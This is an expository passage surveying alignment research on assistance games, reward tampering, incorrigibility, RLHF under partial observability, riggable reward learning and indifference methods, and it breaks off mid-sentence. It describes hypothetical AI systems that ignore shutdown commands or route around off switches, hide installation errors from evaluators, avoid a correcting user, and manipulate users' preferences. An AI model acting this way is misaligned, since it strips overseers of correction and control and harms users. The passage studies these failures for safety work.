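The proofs that a latent-goal agent has no motive to tamper do not cover cases where its observation model is wrong. In their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues describe an assistance game in which the model is wrong about a single state. The agent pursues the human's hidden goal and never tampers with a sensor, yet it settles in the state the human is trying to leave.

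### The room she wants to leave

The game has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. In each state the agent can choose $a_1$, which leads to $s_1$, or $a_2$, which leads to $s_2$, and the human cannot prevent either move. The agent can also choose $w$, which lets the human's action take effect.

Suppose the agent is a motorised wheelchair, $s_1$ is the kitchen and $s_2$ is the lounge. The chair can drive to either room and stay there, or it can release its wheels so its owner can move it by hand. It watches her hands through a camera to learn which room she prefers. A raised doorstep keeps her from rolling herself out of the kitchen, so what she does there reveals nothing about her preference. In the lounge, she can push towards the door or hold the wheels still. The results depend on a number $p$, which the chair does not know.

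| Her action in the lounge | Chance of reaching the kitchen | Chance of staying in the lounge |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards the door | $1-p$ | $p$ |
| Hold the wheels still | $0.5-p$ | $0.5+p$ |

She prefers the kitchen and $p$ is 0.5, so she pushes every time and gets out half the time. But the camera has a fault in the lounge and always reports that she is holding the wheels. After many days the chair's record shows that she held the wheels on every occasion and rolled into the kitchen on half of them. Two hypotheses fit this record:

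- $H_1$: She wants the kitchen and $p$ is 0.5. She pushes, her pushes work half the time, and the camera is wrong.
- $H_2$: She wants the lounge and $p$ is 0. She holds the wheels, her grip fails half the time, and the camera is right.

Both hypotheses predict the same reports and the same movements, so the record cannot change how likely the chair thinks each one is. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent considers a working sensor more likely than a faulty one. If the chair gives the fault a probability of 10 per cent, and a day in the room she prefers is worth 1, it rates the lounge at 0.9 and the kitchen at 0.1. It drives to the lounge and keeps her there. She gets 0 a day, the worst possible result, while the chair expects 0.9.

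The example depends on several conditions holding together. The fault has to be in the only room where her actions are evidence of her preference. The chair must be able to stay there against her will. It must also not know $p$. If it knew that holding the wheels always kept it still, it could infer that the camera was faulty from rolling out of the lounge while the camera showed a firm grip. It would also help if she could tell the chair, while in the kitchen, how she felt about the lounge, because the chair would then have evidence besides the lounge camera.

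### Objections to the example

One objection is that the chair can do things its owner cannot. The chair can move from the kitchen to the lounge at will, but she cannot, so she never gets to show that she would refuse to go. If the chair could take only the actions available to her, its opinion of the lounge would not matter. Defenders of the example reply that the chair does not need the power to go there, because chance could carry it into the lounge from time to time. The example requires only that the chair can insist on staying once it is there, and that her behaviour in the kitchen reveals nothing.

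This reply seems right, but it implies that part of the objection is right too. A chair that could not overrule her would do much less harm with the same false belief, so limiting what an assistant can force on people protects them even when the assistant's inferences are wrong.

Another objection is that the example relies on a broken sensor, when the more natural failure is a person acting against her own preferences or a machine acting in her place. A programmer might connect the chair to an automatic system that always sends "hold", and the chair would have no built-in way to distinguish that system from its owner. The same mathematics covers a person under the influence of drugs or propaganda. But the broken sensor is a useful example because it shows that the agent can go wrong even if the human is perfectly rational. It is also realistic, since small changes to an image can make a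 neural network misclassify it.

Adding more sources does not fully solve the problem either. If the same fault affected the lounge, the hall and the bedroom, their reports would agree, and the chair would have more evidence for the wrong conclusion. This is why the majority-vote guarantee in the same paper holds only if the number of corrupt states is limited.

### Error or motive

Everitt and colleagues conclude that highly intelligent agents of this kind "may be prone to wireheading", because they may find states that look excellent on all the local evidence. The word describes the outcome here, since the chair stays where its observations are false and favourable, but not the motive. The chair did not cause the fault, and the fault does not help it achieve its objective, which is to have its owner in the room she prefers. If it learned that the camera was faulty, it would drive to the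 kitchen.

For the owner stuck in the lounge, this distinction matters only once someone tries to fix the problem. A chair whose goal was favourable camera reports would have a reason to keep a repairer away, whereas the mistaken chair has no reason to resist a repair that would benefit it. However, it has to recognise the repairer's message as evidence. Everitt and colleagues (2021) warn that an agent will not learn from a correction it judges uninformative. This is harmless if the correction is mistaken, but an agent with the wrong likelihood may also dismiss a correct one.

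Training does not easily remove such errors, because the chair never observes whether its owner wanted to be in the lounge. It can only compare its predictions with what the camera reports and where it ends up, and $H_2$ predicts both perfectly. The designer therefore has to supply the likelihood, and could check the camera against a second one only by making a further assumption about the second camera.

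### Noisily rational choice

The likelihood that designers most often supply treats people as noisily rational, or Boltzmann rational. It assumes that a person usually picks the better option and makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. If her goal is $\theta$, the probability that she chooses action $a$ is

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\theta(a')}}$$

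Here $Q_\theta(a)$ is the total reward she can expect after $a$ if her goal is $\theta$, and the sum is over all the actions open to her. $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses the better action. If leaving the frying pan on the hob is worth 2 more to her than putting it away, she leaves it there 55 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, 88 per cent with $\beta = 1$ and 99.8 per cent with $\beta = 3$.

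The formula lets a robot learn from imperfect people, since one odd choice does not overturn its beliefs. But a robot using it treats every recorded choice as the person's own attempt to get what she wants. Suppose the household robot is unsure whether its owner wants bare counters. If she does, pressing thumbs-up is worth 2 more to her than thumbs-down, and if she does not, it is worth 2 less. With $\beta = 1$, each thumbs-up multiplies the odds that she wants bare counters by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the robot forged ten presses itself, the formula would still multiply the odds by almost 500 million.

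Lowering $\beta$ would slow this down but not fix it. The formula treats noise as an independent random error in each choice, and such errors tend to cancel out over time. Forged button presses or a camera that always reports "hold" produce errors in the same direction every time, so more data makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

### An assistant that will not stop

Assistance games became attractive partly because they seemed to solve the problem of switching a machine off. A robot that is uncertain about its owner's goal has a reason to obey when she reaches for the switch, because her decision tells it that carrying on would probably be bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove that reason. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

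In his example the human recommends actions and the robot decides whether to follow them. Her goal depends on a parameter $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only she knows. The robot chooses between a safe plan and a risky one. In 90 per cent of cases its programmers have correctly entered the formula for the risky plan's reward, $2 - 52\theta$. In the other 10 per cent they have made a sign error and entered $2 + 52\theta$.

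| Plan | Reward if $\theta = 0$ | Reward if $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Risky, in reality | 2 | −50 |
| Risky, as the faulty robot scores it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot is still uncertain about $\theta$, but its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to listen to the human. It scores the risky plan above the safe one under both values of $\theta$, so learning more about $\theta$ would not change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. The other 95 per cent can raise it by at most 1.9, so she expects to lose overall whatever she recommends.

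An off switch worth 0 does not help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing and ignores an instruction to shut down. Carey then considers a robot whose code forces it to shut down on command. The human can now recommend the safe plan and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one, which gives her an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route around the states where the switch works, it takes it, and the human again expects to lose.

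Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not reliably fix this. If the reward is large, even a correctly programmed robot switches itself off and does no useful work. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have received by continuing from that point, the robot has no reason to resist the switch once it gets there. But it will then go around the switch if doing so gains it even slightly more reward, perhaps because it can use the switch's parts for something else, and will accept shutdown if going around loses it even a little.

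Earlier theorems show that a robot's departures from human orders do no harm on average, but they assume that the robot has the correct probabilities for the human's goal. Carey's faulty robot has the wrong probabilities, and more evidence will not correct them. He accepts that the theorems apply to a robot whose prior and reward formula contain no errors, but he objects that people want an off switch for the occasions when something else has failed. He prefers designs whose safety depends on one small, verified component to designs that need an entire prior to be right.

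A robot whose prior included the possibility of a sign error would regain some reason to listen. Carey replies that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and goals is intractable. Designers therefore have to use shortcuts, and a robot that allows for some errors can still ignore orders because of errors it doesn't allow for.

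*Human Control* (2023) later gives four conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down when it is certain that a vigilant human would ask it to. The agent must be able to infer a relevant hidden variable from its observations, control whether it shuts down, and know what the human has observed. The human must never request shutdown when continuing would be better. Carey's faulty robot fails because it draws the wrong conclusions about the human's goal. Knowing what the human has observed is a separate difficulty, since an assistant and its user often see different things.

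### Feedback on appearances

So far the machine has misread a person who knew what was happening, but she may also misread the machine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and the system learns to score well on it. The usual version assumes that people see everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens if they do not.

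In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and the evaluator sees only a log. When a package does not appear in the log, she does not know whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. Suppose she values a failed installation at −5 and a skipped one at 0, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a package missing from the log failed to install. She then rates a failed installation at −5 if the error message is visible but at −0.5 if it is hidden, so training on her choices teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

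Lang and colleagues keep the noisily rational formula but apply it to what the evaluator believes. Let $G(\vec s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $\vec s$, and let $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)$ be the value she expects after seeing whatever part of it reaches her. The overestimation error is

$$E^+(\vec s) = \max\bigl(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)\bigr)$$

For the hidden failure it is 4.5. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if, on average, it has a higher overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator. The definition concerns the policy's effect on her beliefs and does not require an intention to deceive.

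The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a policy leads the evaluator to underestimate its work less but serves her true goals less well. An assistant might print pages of progress messages that she would rather not read, because she would otherwise suspect that it had done nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that when what she sees is fully determined by what happens, a policy that looks best to her but is not must show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best policy that does not also look best to her.

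This is the same problem as the wheelchair's, except that here the evaluator lacks information. Under the learning program's observation model, she rates what happened, but she actually rated what she believed had happened. If she knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the two would match on average, but Lang and colleagues regard that case as unrealistic. They also note that real people are not noisily rational, and they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as those in their model.

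### Correcting for what the evaluator cannot see

Even if the learning program knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each observation, her choices may not determine her goal. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so her feedback reveals only the average value she places on the two cases. If she considers them equally likely and the average is 6, she might value both at 6, or one at 0 and the other at 12. An assistant that adopted the wrong pair could have a reason to suppress errors even with a correct model of her beliefs. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty about her values the ambiguity. It is zero in some environments, including their example with the progress messages.

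Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations with an artificial evaluator. The standard method never found the best policy. The method that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three simulations, though in one of these the theory still predicted ambiguity, and they attributed that success to luck. In the fourth, ambiguity remained and the assistant kept hiding errors.

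Nobody will know a person's beliefs exactly, so the correction's sensitivity to mistakes matters a great deal. When there is no ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs, of size $\rho$, changes the inferred values by at most

$$\rho \cdot \lVert G \rVert \cdot Q$$

where $\lVert G \rVert$ is the overall size of the true values and $Q$ depends on how well the evaluator's beliefs separate one possible goal from another. The resulting loss is also bounded. This is better news than Carey's example, in which one wrong sign leads to disaster, but the two results are compatible. A sign error is not a small error, and $Q$ can become very large when two different goals would produce almost the same feedback.

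### Assistants that interfere for the user's benefit

The assistant in the log example learned to please its evaluator. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant that truly shares her goal often, but not always, avoids interfering with what she observes.

In a favourable case, an assistant tries to install a package on a machine with logging switched off, and the attempt succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if the package is installed and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, running it would lose her 0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its errors. More generally, if the assistant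 knows nothing that the user does not, it never needs to hide anything from her.

Emmons and colleagues count an action as interference if it gives the user less information about the world than another available action with the same effects and immediate reward. They find three reasons an assistant that perfectly shares the user's goals might interfere.

An assistant may hide information because it has no other way to communicate what it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a package, and only the assistant knows which of them will work with her other software. If it cannot send her a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal destroys information when considered alone, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that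 when the assistant's whole policy is judged this way, there is always at least one best solution that avoids interference. The assistant would also have no need to hide entries if it could send the user unlimited messages, although she would need time to read them and might misunderstand them.

The assistant may also show the user something false to learn what she prefers. In another example, she has to choose between two computers that both have ordinary processors. She cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors and only a little about the brand of an ordinary one. The assistant disguises one of the two as a graphics machine and watches which she picks, so that it can choose well for her later. Claim 4 allows a direct learner to want more informative data, so it does not rule out this motive. The assistant learns the truth about her goal and deceives nobody about it, but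 it does so by misrepresenting the computer. She could avoid the trick by using her choice between the two real computers as a code for her wider preference, but people rarely behave like that. If she and the assistant can send each other messages, it doesn't need the disguise.

Finally, less information may help a person who makes mistakes. A user has to choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. With the noisily rational formula and $\beta = 1$:

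| What she reads | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual | 73% if it is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.86 |

The assistant therefore gives her the summary. Emmons and colleagues explain that a long manual is easier to misinterpret, but length does not appear in their calculation. The manual does worse because, in the formula, people are more careless when they know that little is at stake. Whether real users would benefit from the summary depends on whether they err in this way, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work.

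Another simulation had a user choose among five products, each with one quality that she could see and another that the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left her no choice. When she was more reliable, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. If the assistant had no private information, each additional product it hid lowered the average result. The more private information it had, the more hiding products helped.

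All this interference is benign in that it serves the user's actual goal. A user who knows the assistant's policy can also keep her beliefs calibrated, so things she considers 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. She is less certain than she might have been, but not systematically wrong. This is why Emmons and colleagues call it interference rather than deception.

Both safeguards are weaker outside the model. A user who sees a shortened list may not know what rule the assistant followed, and an assistant that has misread her goal will shorten the list in the wrong way, hiding options that might have led her to correct it. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

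### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) tries to make correcting for what evaluators cannot see more practical. It cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the learning program had been given the evaluators' beliefs, it could have credited their approval to grasping.

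People do not form probabilities over every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the ball is in the hand. The evaluator gives each feature a value and rates an observation by adding up the values of the features she believes to be present:

$$G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_o(\omega)\,R(\omega)$$

Here $\epsilon_o(\omega)$ is how strongly she believes, after observing $o$, that feature $\omega$ is present, and $R(\omega)$ is how much she values it. The true value of what happened uses the same $R$ but the features that were actually present.

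Suppose the household robot's owner rates photographs of her kitchen. She gives 5 to one that convinces her the plates are clean and the floor is swept, and 3 to one that convinces her only that the plates are clean. The robot can work out that clean plates are worth 3 to her and a swept floor 2. If it knows that dirty plates were in the oven when the first photograph was taken, it can give that kitchen its true value of 2. But if every photograph led her to believe either both things or neither, the robot would learn only that together they are worth 5. Lang and Forré call a model complete when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity about the value of anything that can happen.

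To use the method, the designer has to know which features the evaluator cares about, how strongly each is present in any course of events, and what she will believe after any observation. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify all this exactly, but they prove that a rougher model is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the exact model allows. Such a model may use different features from the evaluator's, provided that a linear map turns its features into hers and is consistent with her beliefs about each observation.

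They suggest that large pretrained AI models might supply the features, because researchers can already translate some internal states of language models into concepts people recognise. They present this as a preliminary proposal for others to test. Using a pretrained model this way would also shift part of the designer's burden to that model, which would have to represent the evaluator's beliefs correctly in exactly the cases where she is being misled.

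## Goals the agent can change, and goals fixed by a counterfactual

An agent can read its evidence correctly and still serve a goal it should not have, if it has changed the preferences of the person who supplies the evidence. Suppose the household robot's owner likes freshly cooked dinners, and the robot's cooking is worth 0.6 an evening to her. The robot can also heat tinned soup, which it never gets wrong. If it praised soup all spring and served disappointing stews, she might come to prefer soup, which would then be worth 1 an evening. Her requests for soup would be sincere, and the app would report them accurately.

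Claim 4, the result that a direct learner only wants its data to be more informative, does not cover this robot. Everitt and colleagues assumed that nothing the agent does can change the hidden goal $\Theta$. If the robot's objective is instead whatever its owner wants on the evening in question, the goal becomes a quantity $\Theta_t$ that changes over time, and a new chain appears:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

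None of the robot's later decisions is on this chain, so the robot can have a direct motive to change what she wants. In the soup example, it gains 0.4 an evening by doing so. Hiding the goal from the agent gives no protection unless the agent is also unable to influence the goal.

Whether the soup campaign counts as tampering depends on which of her goals the channel should convey. Kumar and colleagues judge feedback against a person's preferences before any manipulation, so by their standard the campaign corrupts it. But the channel still accurately conveys what she wants now.

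### Learning as a map from histories to goals

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. A history $h$ is the complete record of an agent's actions and observations. A learning process $\rho$ is a rule that gives each reward function $R$ a probability for every such history, written $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. The agent rates a policy $\pi$ by how well the resulting history scores under the reward function that the same history leads it to learn:

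$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

Here $\xi$ is the agent's prior over possible environments. The history appears in this formula twice, so the agent can raise the value either by doing better at a goal or by learning a goal that is easier to achieve.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the agent merely finds out which environment it is in. There must be a distribution $\eta$, giving each reward function a probability in each environment, such that

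$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

This is Bayesian learning about a fact that the agent cannot change.

Unriggability is a weaker condition, which requires only that the agent cannot shift the outcome of its learning on average. Let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$ be the average of the reward functions that the agent considers possible after history $h$. The process is unriggable if

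$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, both at the start and from any later point. If it is not, the process is riggable.

### Asking a parent about a career

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. The kind of process depends on what the parents would say.

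| What the child knows beforehand | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | None, since both give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | The answer may change, but the chance of "banker" stays at 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child picks its own goal | Riggable |

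With separate coin tosses, the child cannot improve its chances of getting the easier goal, but no fact about the world determines which career is right. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child would become certain of banking if it asked her and of medicine if it asked him.

A chess example shows why this can matter. A coin will decide which colour the agent plays, and its goal will be for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that reverses the goal. Whether or not it does so, it has an even chance of learning that white should win, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that presses the switch earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. Keeping an average constant is therefore not enough to stop manipulation. (Everitt and Hutter's constraint on value learners also keeps an average constant,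 but it is stricter because it does so separately for each state an action might lead to.)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process, over a rich enough set of environments, that has the same average reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is best under both. But the constructed goals can be peculiar. In the coin-toss case, if both parents would say "banker", the constructed goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The equivalence is in the agent's behaviour, and does not show that the child was discovering anything about which career suits it.

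Riggable processes can lead an agent to harm itself by every standard it is considering. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking its father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never does this if the process is unriggable. They also prove that any riggable process would produce such behaviour with some other choice of reward functions. A riggable process may therefore seem harmless only because of the particular goals involved.

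### The parents in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. The agent moves on a twelve-square grid. The father is one step west of its starting square, the mother two steps east, a pile of money one step north and a stethoscope one step south. The money gives a banker a reward of 10, the stethoscope gives a doctor a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and gives each career half the weight until then. A counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent walked straight to her, which the researchers counted as the correct answer.

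| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (riggable) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (riggable) | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses (influenceable) | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, equally likely either way (uninfluenceable) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

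When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent still wastes four steps walking over to hear it, because only the actual answer changes its goal. When both parents are certain to say "doctor", it refuses to ask, even though it could predict the answer, because staying undecided lets it count half the value of the money. When coin tosses decide the answers, it asks the father because he is nearer.

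The 2.45 figure depends on counting the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent would have earned its 5.2. The pointless walk and the refusal to ask are stronger evidence against riggable learning, because the walk wastes reward under either goal, and the parents agree in the case where the agent refuses to ask.

### What the principal would have said

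The counterfactual agent is an example of a repair that works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope containing a description of the agent's goal. The agent cannot influence the goal if it is whatever the envelope contained an hour ago, but can write its own if the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour. The designers could instead tell the agent to pursue what someone would have put in the envelope during the next hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still slip in a note, but it would learn nothing from the note about what would otherwise have been there.

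A counterfactual goal definition of this kind needs a default policy $\pi_0$, such as staying switched off. It turns a learning process $\rho$ into

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The agent's actual policy does not appear in the formula, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

Everitt and colleagues reach a matching result using causal influence diagrams. Their agent pursues the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. According to Claim 5, under assumptions close to those of Claim 4, the agent's only possible motive for influencing its actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user corrects its reward program can predict that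 she would have set the program to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

To estimate such a goal, the agent infers from its history how things stood at the beginning, then predicts what would have followed from there under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, write the probability that an event $X$ would have happened as

$$\sum_{s} P(s_0 = s \mid h)\; P(X \mid s_0 = s, \pi_0)$$

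where $s_0$ is the initial state.

Suppose the soup robot's harmless policy is to clean and never mention food. In January its owner is equally likely to be a keen or a reluctant cook. Under the harmless policy, a keen cook would ask for fresh dinners in June with a probability of 90 per cent, and a reluctant one with a probability of 20 per cent. After a soup campaign, these figures fall to 30 and 5 per cent. Before any campaign, the robot therefore puts the probability that she would ask for fresh dinners under the harmless policy at 55 per cent. If it campaigns and she asks for soup, the probability that she was a keen cook drops from 50 to 42 per cent, which lowers the robot's 55 per cent estimate to about 50 per cent. If she still asks for fresh dinners, which is less likely, the estimate rises to 80 per cent. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the two estimates average 55 per cent,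 so the robot cannot expect to gain an easier goal by campaigning.

### What the estimate requires

A direct learner depends on a likelihood that it cannot learn from data, because it never observes its owner's true goal. A counterfactual goal avoids this problem because it is the outcome of a process the agent can observe. The robot has heard many requests and can learn what leads to them. It only has to predict what its owner would have asked for, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour does not determine a person's goals does not prevent this. But the request itself becomes the goal, including any mistake in it. If she would have asked for bare counters, the robot may still hide the dirty dishes in the oven.

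The agent needs a correct causal model instead of a likelihood. Everitt and colleagues require that requests arise from stable mechanisms that the agent can learn and that work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. If the robot wrongly believed that praising soup has no effect on people, it would treat her request for soup as spontaneous. Its estimate that she would have wanted fresh dinners would then fall to 28 per cent instead of 50. The robot would have no incentive to cause this error, but the error would still lead it to serve soup.

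The robot cannot check the estimate directly, because it never sees the spring in which it kept quiet. It can learn how she behaves when left alone only from periods when it did leave her alone, or from other people whose tastes develop similarly. Evidence from before the robot arrived helps, but anything it learns later comes through channels it can influence. The robot can therefore still affect its evidence about the goal, even though the counterfactual prevents it from changing the goal itself.

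Armstrong and colleagues note that if the learning process is to ask a parent, its designers must also specify what "asking" and "parent" mean, a problem the paper leaves unsolved. They add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must settle a great deal in advance.

### Changes of mind that do not count

An agent with a counterfactual goal may ignore a real correction if the person would not have made it under the harmless policy. Suppose the robot cooks with peanuts for the first time, and its owner discovers that she is allergic to them. She tells it never to use peanuts again. Her change of mind is legitimate, but the robot's cooking caused it. She would not have discovered the allergy or made the request if the robot had only cleaned. The robot therefore has no reason to obey, unless in that case she would have made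 a broader request, such as not to make her ill.

Fixing the goal at a set date, like the contents of the envelope an hour ago, is simpler because it requires no prediction of an alternative history. But it excludes every later change of mind, whatever the cause. If the goal were fixed in January and the owner became a vegetarian in April, the robot would still serve the meals she wanted in January. The counterfactual robot would adapt if it thought she would have become a vegetarian anyway.

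*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that fixing the date does not stop an agent from influencing people. In the paper's model, a person's state of mind $\theta$ can change at every step, partly because of what the AI does, and each state of mind has its own reward function. In one example, Bob does not want his AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. If the designers record his preferences after he has become one, the AI keeps showing him theories and draws him back if he drifts away from them. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he may give the same answer.

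An AI can also change people while giving them what they originally wanted. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him to write poetry and keeps him at it, even though each step is a loss of 10 by his new standards. Fixing the AI's goal as what Derek would have wanted without the AI would not prevent this, because he would still have wanted to be a poet. If the agent can't influence a goal, it has no motive to change it into an easier one, but it may still have reasons to change the person.

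### Making the agent indifferent

Another approach, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call indifference methods, adjusts an agent's rewards so that the agent gains nothing from influencing a particular event. These methods are simple enough to apply to a reward function people do not fully understand, and they do not rely on the agent being less capable than its controllers.

One example is a robot at a concert where only adults may drink. At the door it gives wristbands to people it judges to be adults, and later it sells drinks. Half the visitors are adults, and judging a visitor by appearance is right two times in three. The robot loses 1 if it asks for identification. Humans check 1 per cent of visitors, and the robot loses 1 if a check reveals that it made the wrong decision. It gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. The robot's best policy is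 to give everyone a wristband and sell them all drinks.

One remedy is to base the reward for a drink on the counterfactual question of whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. Only adults would have had one, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. It no longer rigs the wristbands, but it still does not check identification, because checking would lose more reward than the information would gain. It judges age by appearance instead, and roughly a third of the people it serves are under age.

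This remedy gives people no control over what the robot does, because their actual decisions do not change what would have happened. Where people need control, Armstrong and O'Rourke tie the reward to events that the agent can neither influence nor tell apart from the ones people care about. At the concert, drinks count only for visitors whom a human happened to check. The robot gains reward by serving a checked adult and loses it by serving a checked minor, and it cannot affect who gets checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that once an event is certain to happen regardless of what the agent does, such an agent maximises the reward attached to that event. A human decision can therefore redirect the agent without giving it a motive to interfere with the decision beforehand.

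Other indifference methods make an agent behave as if an event could never happen. For example, an agent whose reward is constant whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds. Still others switch an agent from one reward function to another while it acts as if it had not anticipated the change.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar indifference in agents that judge the future by their current reward function. If such an agent foresees that a correction will redirect its later actions, it has a motive to prevent the correction. In the rocks and diamonds grid, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that instead plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions does not avoid the user or change the reward program, and it collects diamonds once she has corrected it. But it will not protect the program from accidents, and it may waste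 effort pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them.

They suggest combining this indifference with a counterfactual goal, so that the agent does not resist changes to the learning process itself. The owner with the peanut allergy could then switch the robot from the counterfactual goal to her current instructions.

### Which version of the person counts

The designer of any of these agents has to decide which of a person's preferences it should serve. Carroll and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The researchers compare eight possible objectives.

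| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Her original wishes carry no weight |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Locks in old preferences, and fails Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Rules out improving on the natural course, and fails Derek |
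| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, as long as the AI does not alter how they develop | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and some influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can fail Derek |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often leaves only inaction |

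The natural shifts reward is close to a counterfactual goal. The real-time reward resembles the objective of recommender systems that learn from clicks, and the final reward resembles the usual objective for training language models on user ratings.

Bob's case shows how real-time reward goes wrong. The first conspiracy theory gives a reward of -100 because he does not want to see it. Each one after that gives a reward of 100 because his preferences have changed, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead gets more reward by influencing him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible states of mind. If the AI can move the person irreversibly into a state with a higher long-run average reward, it will do so whenever it plans far enough ahead. Shorter planning does not reliably help, because clickbait raises reward immediately and loses the user's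 trust only later.

ParetoUD is their own attempt to allow beneficial influence without having to say which influence is legitimate. A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if every state of mind the person could reach rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing:

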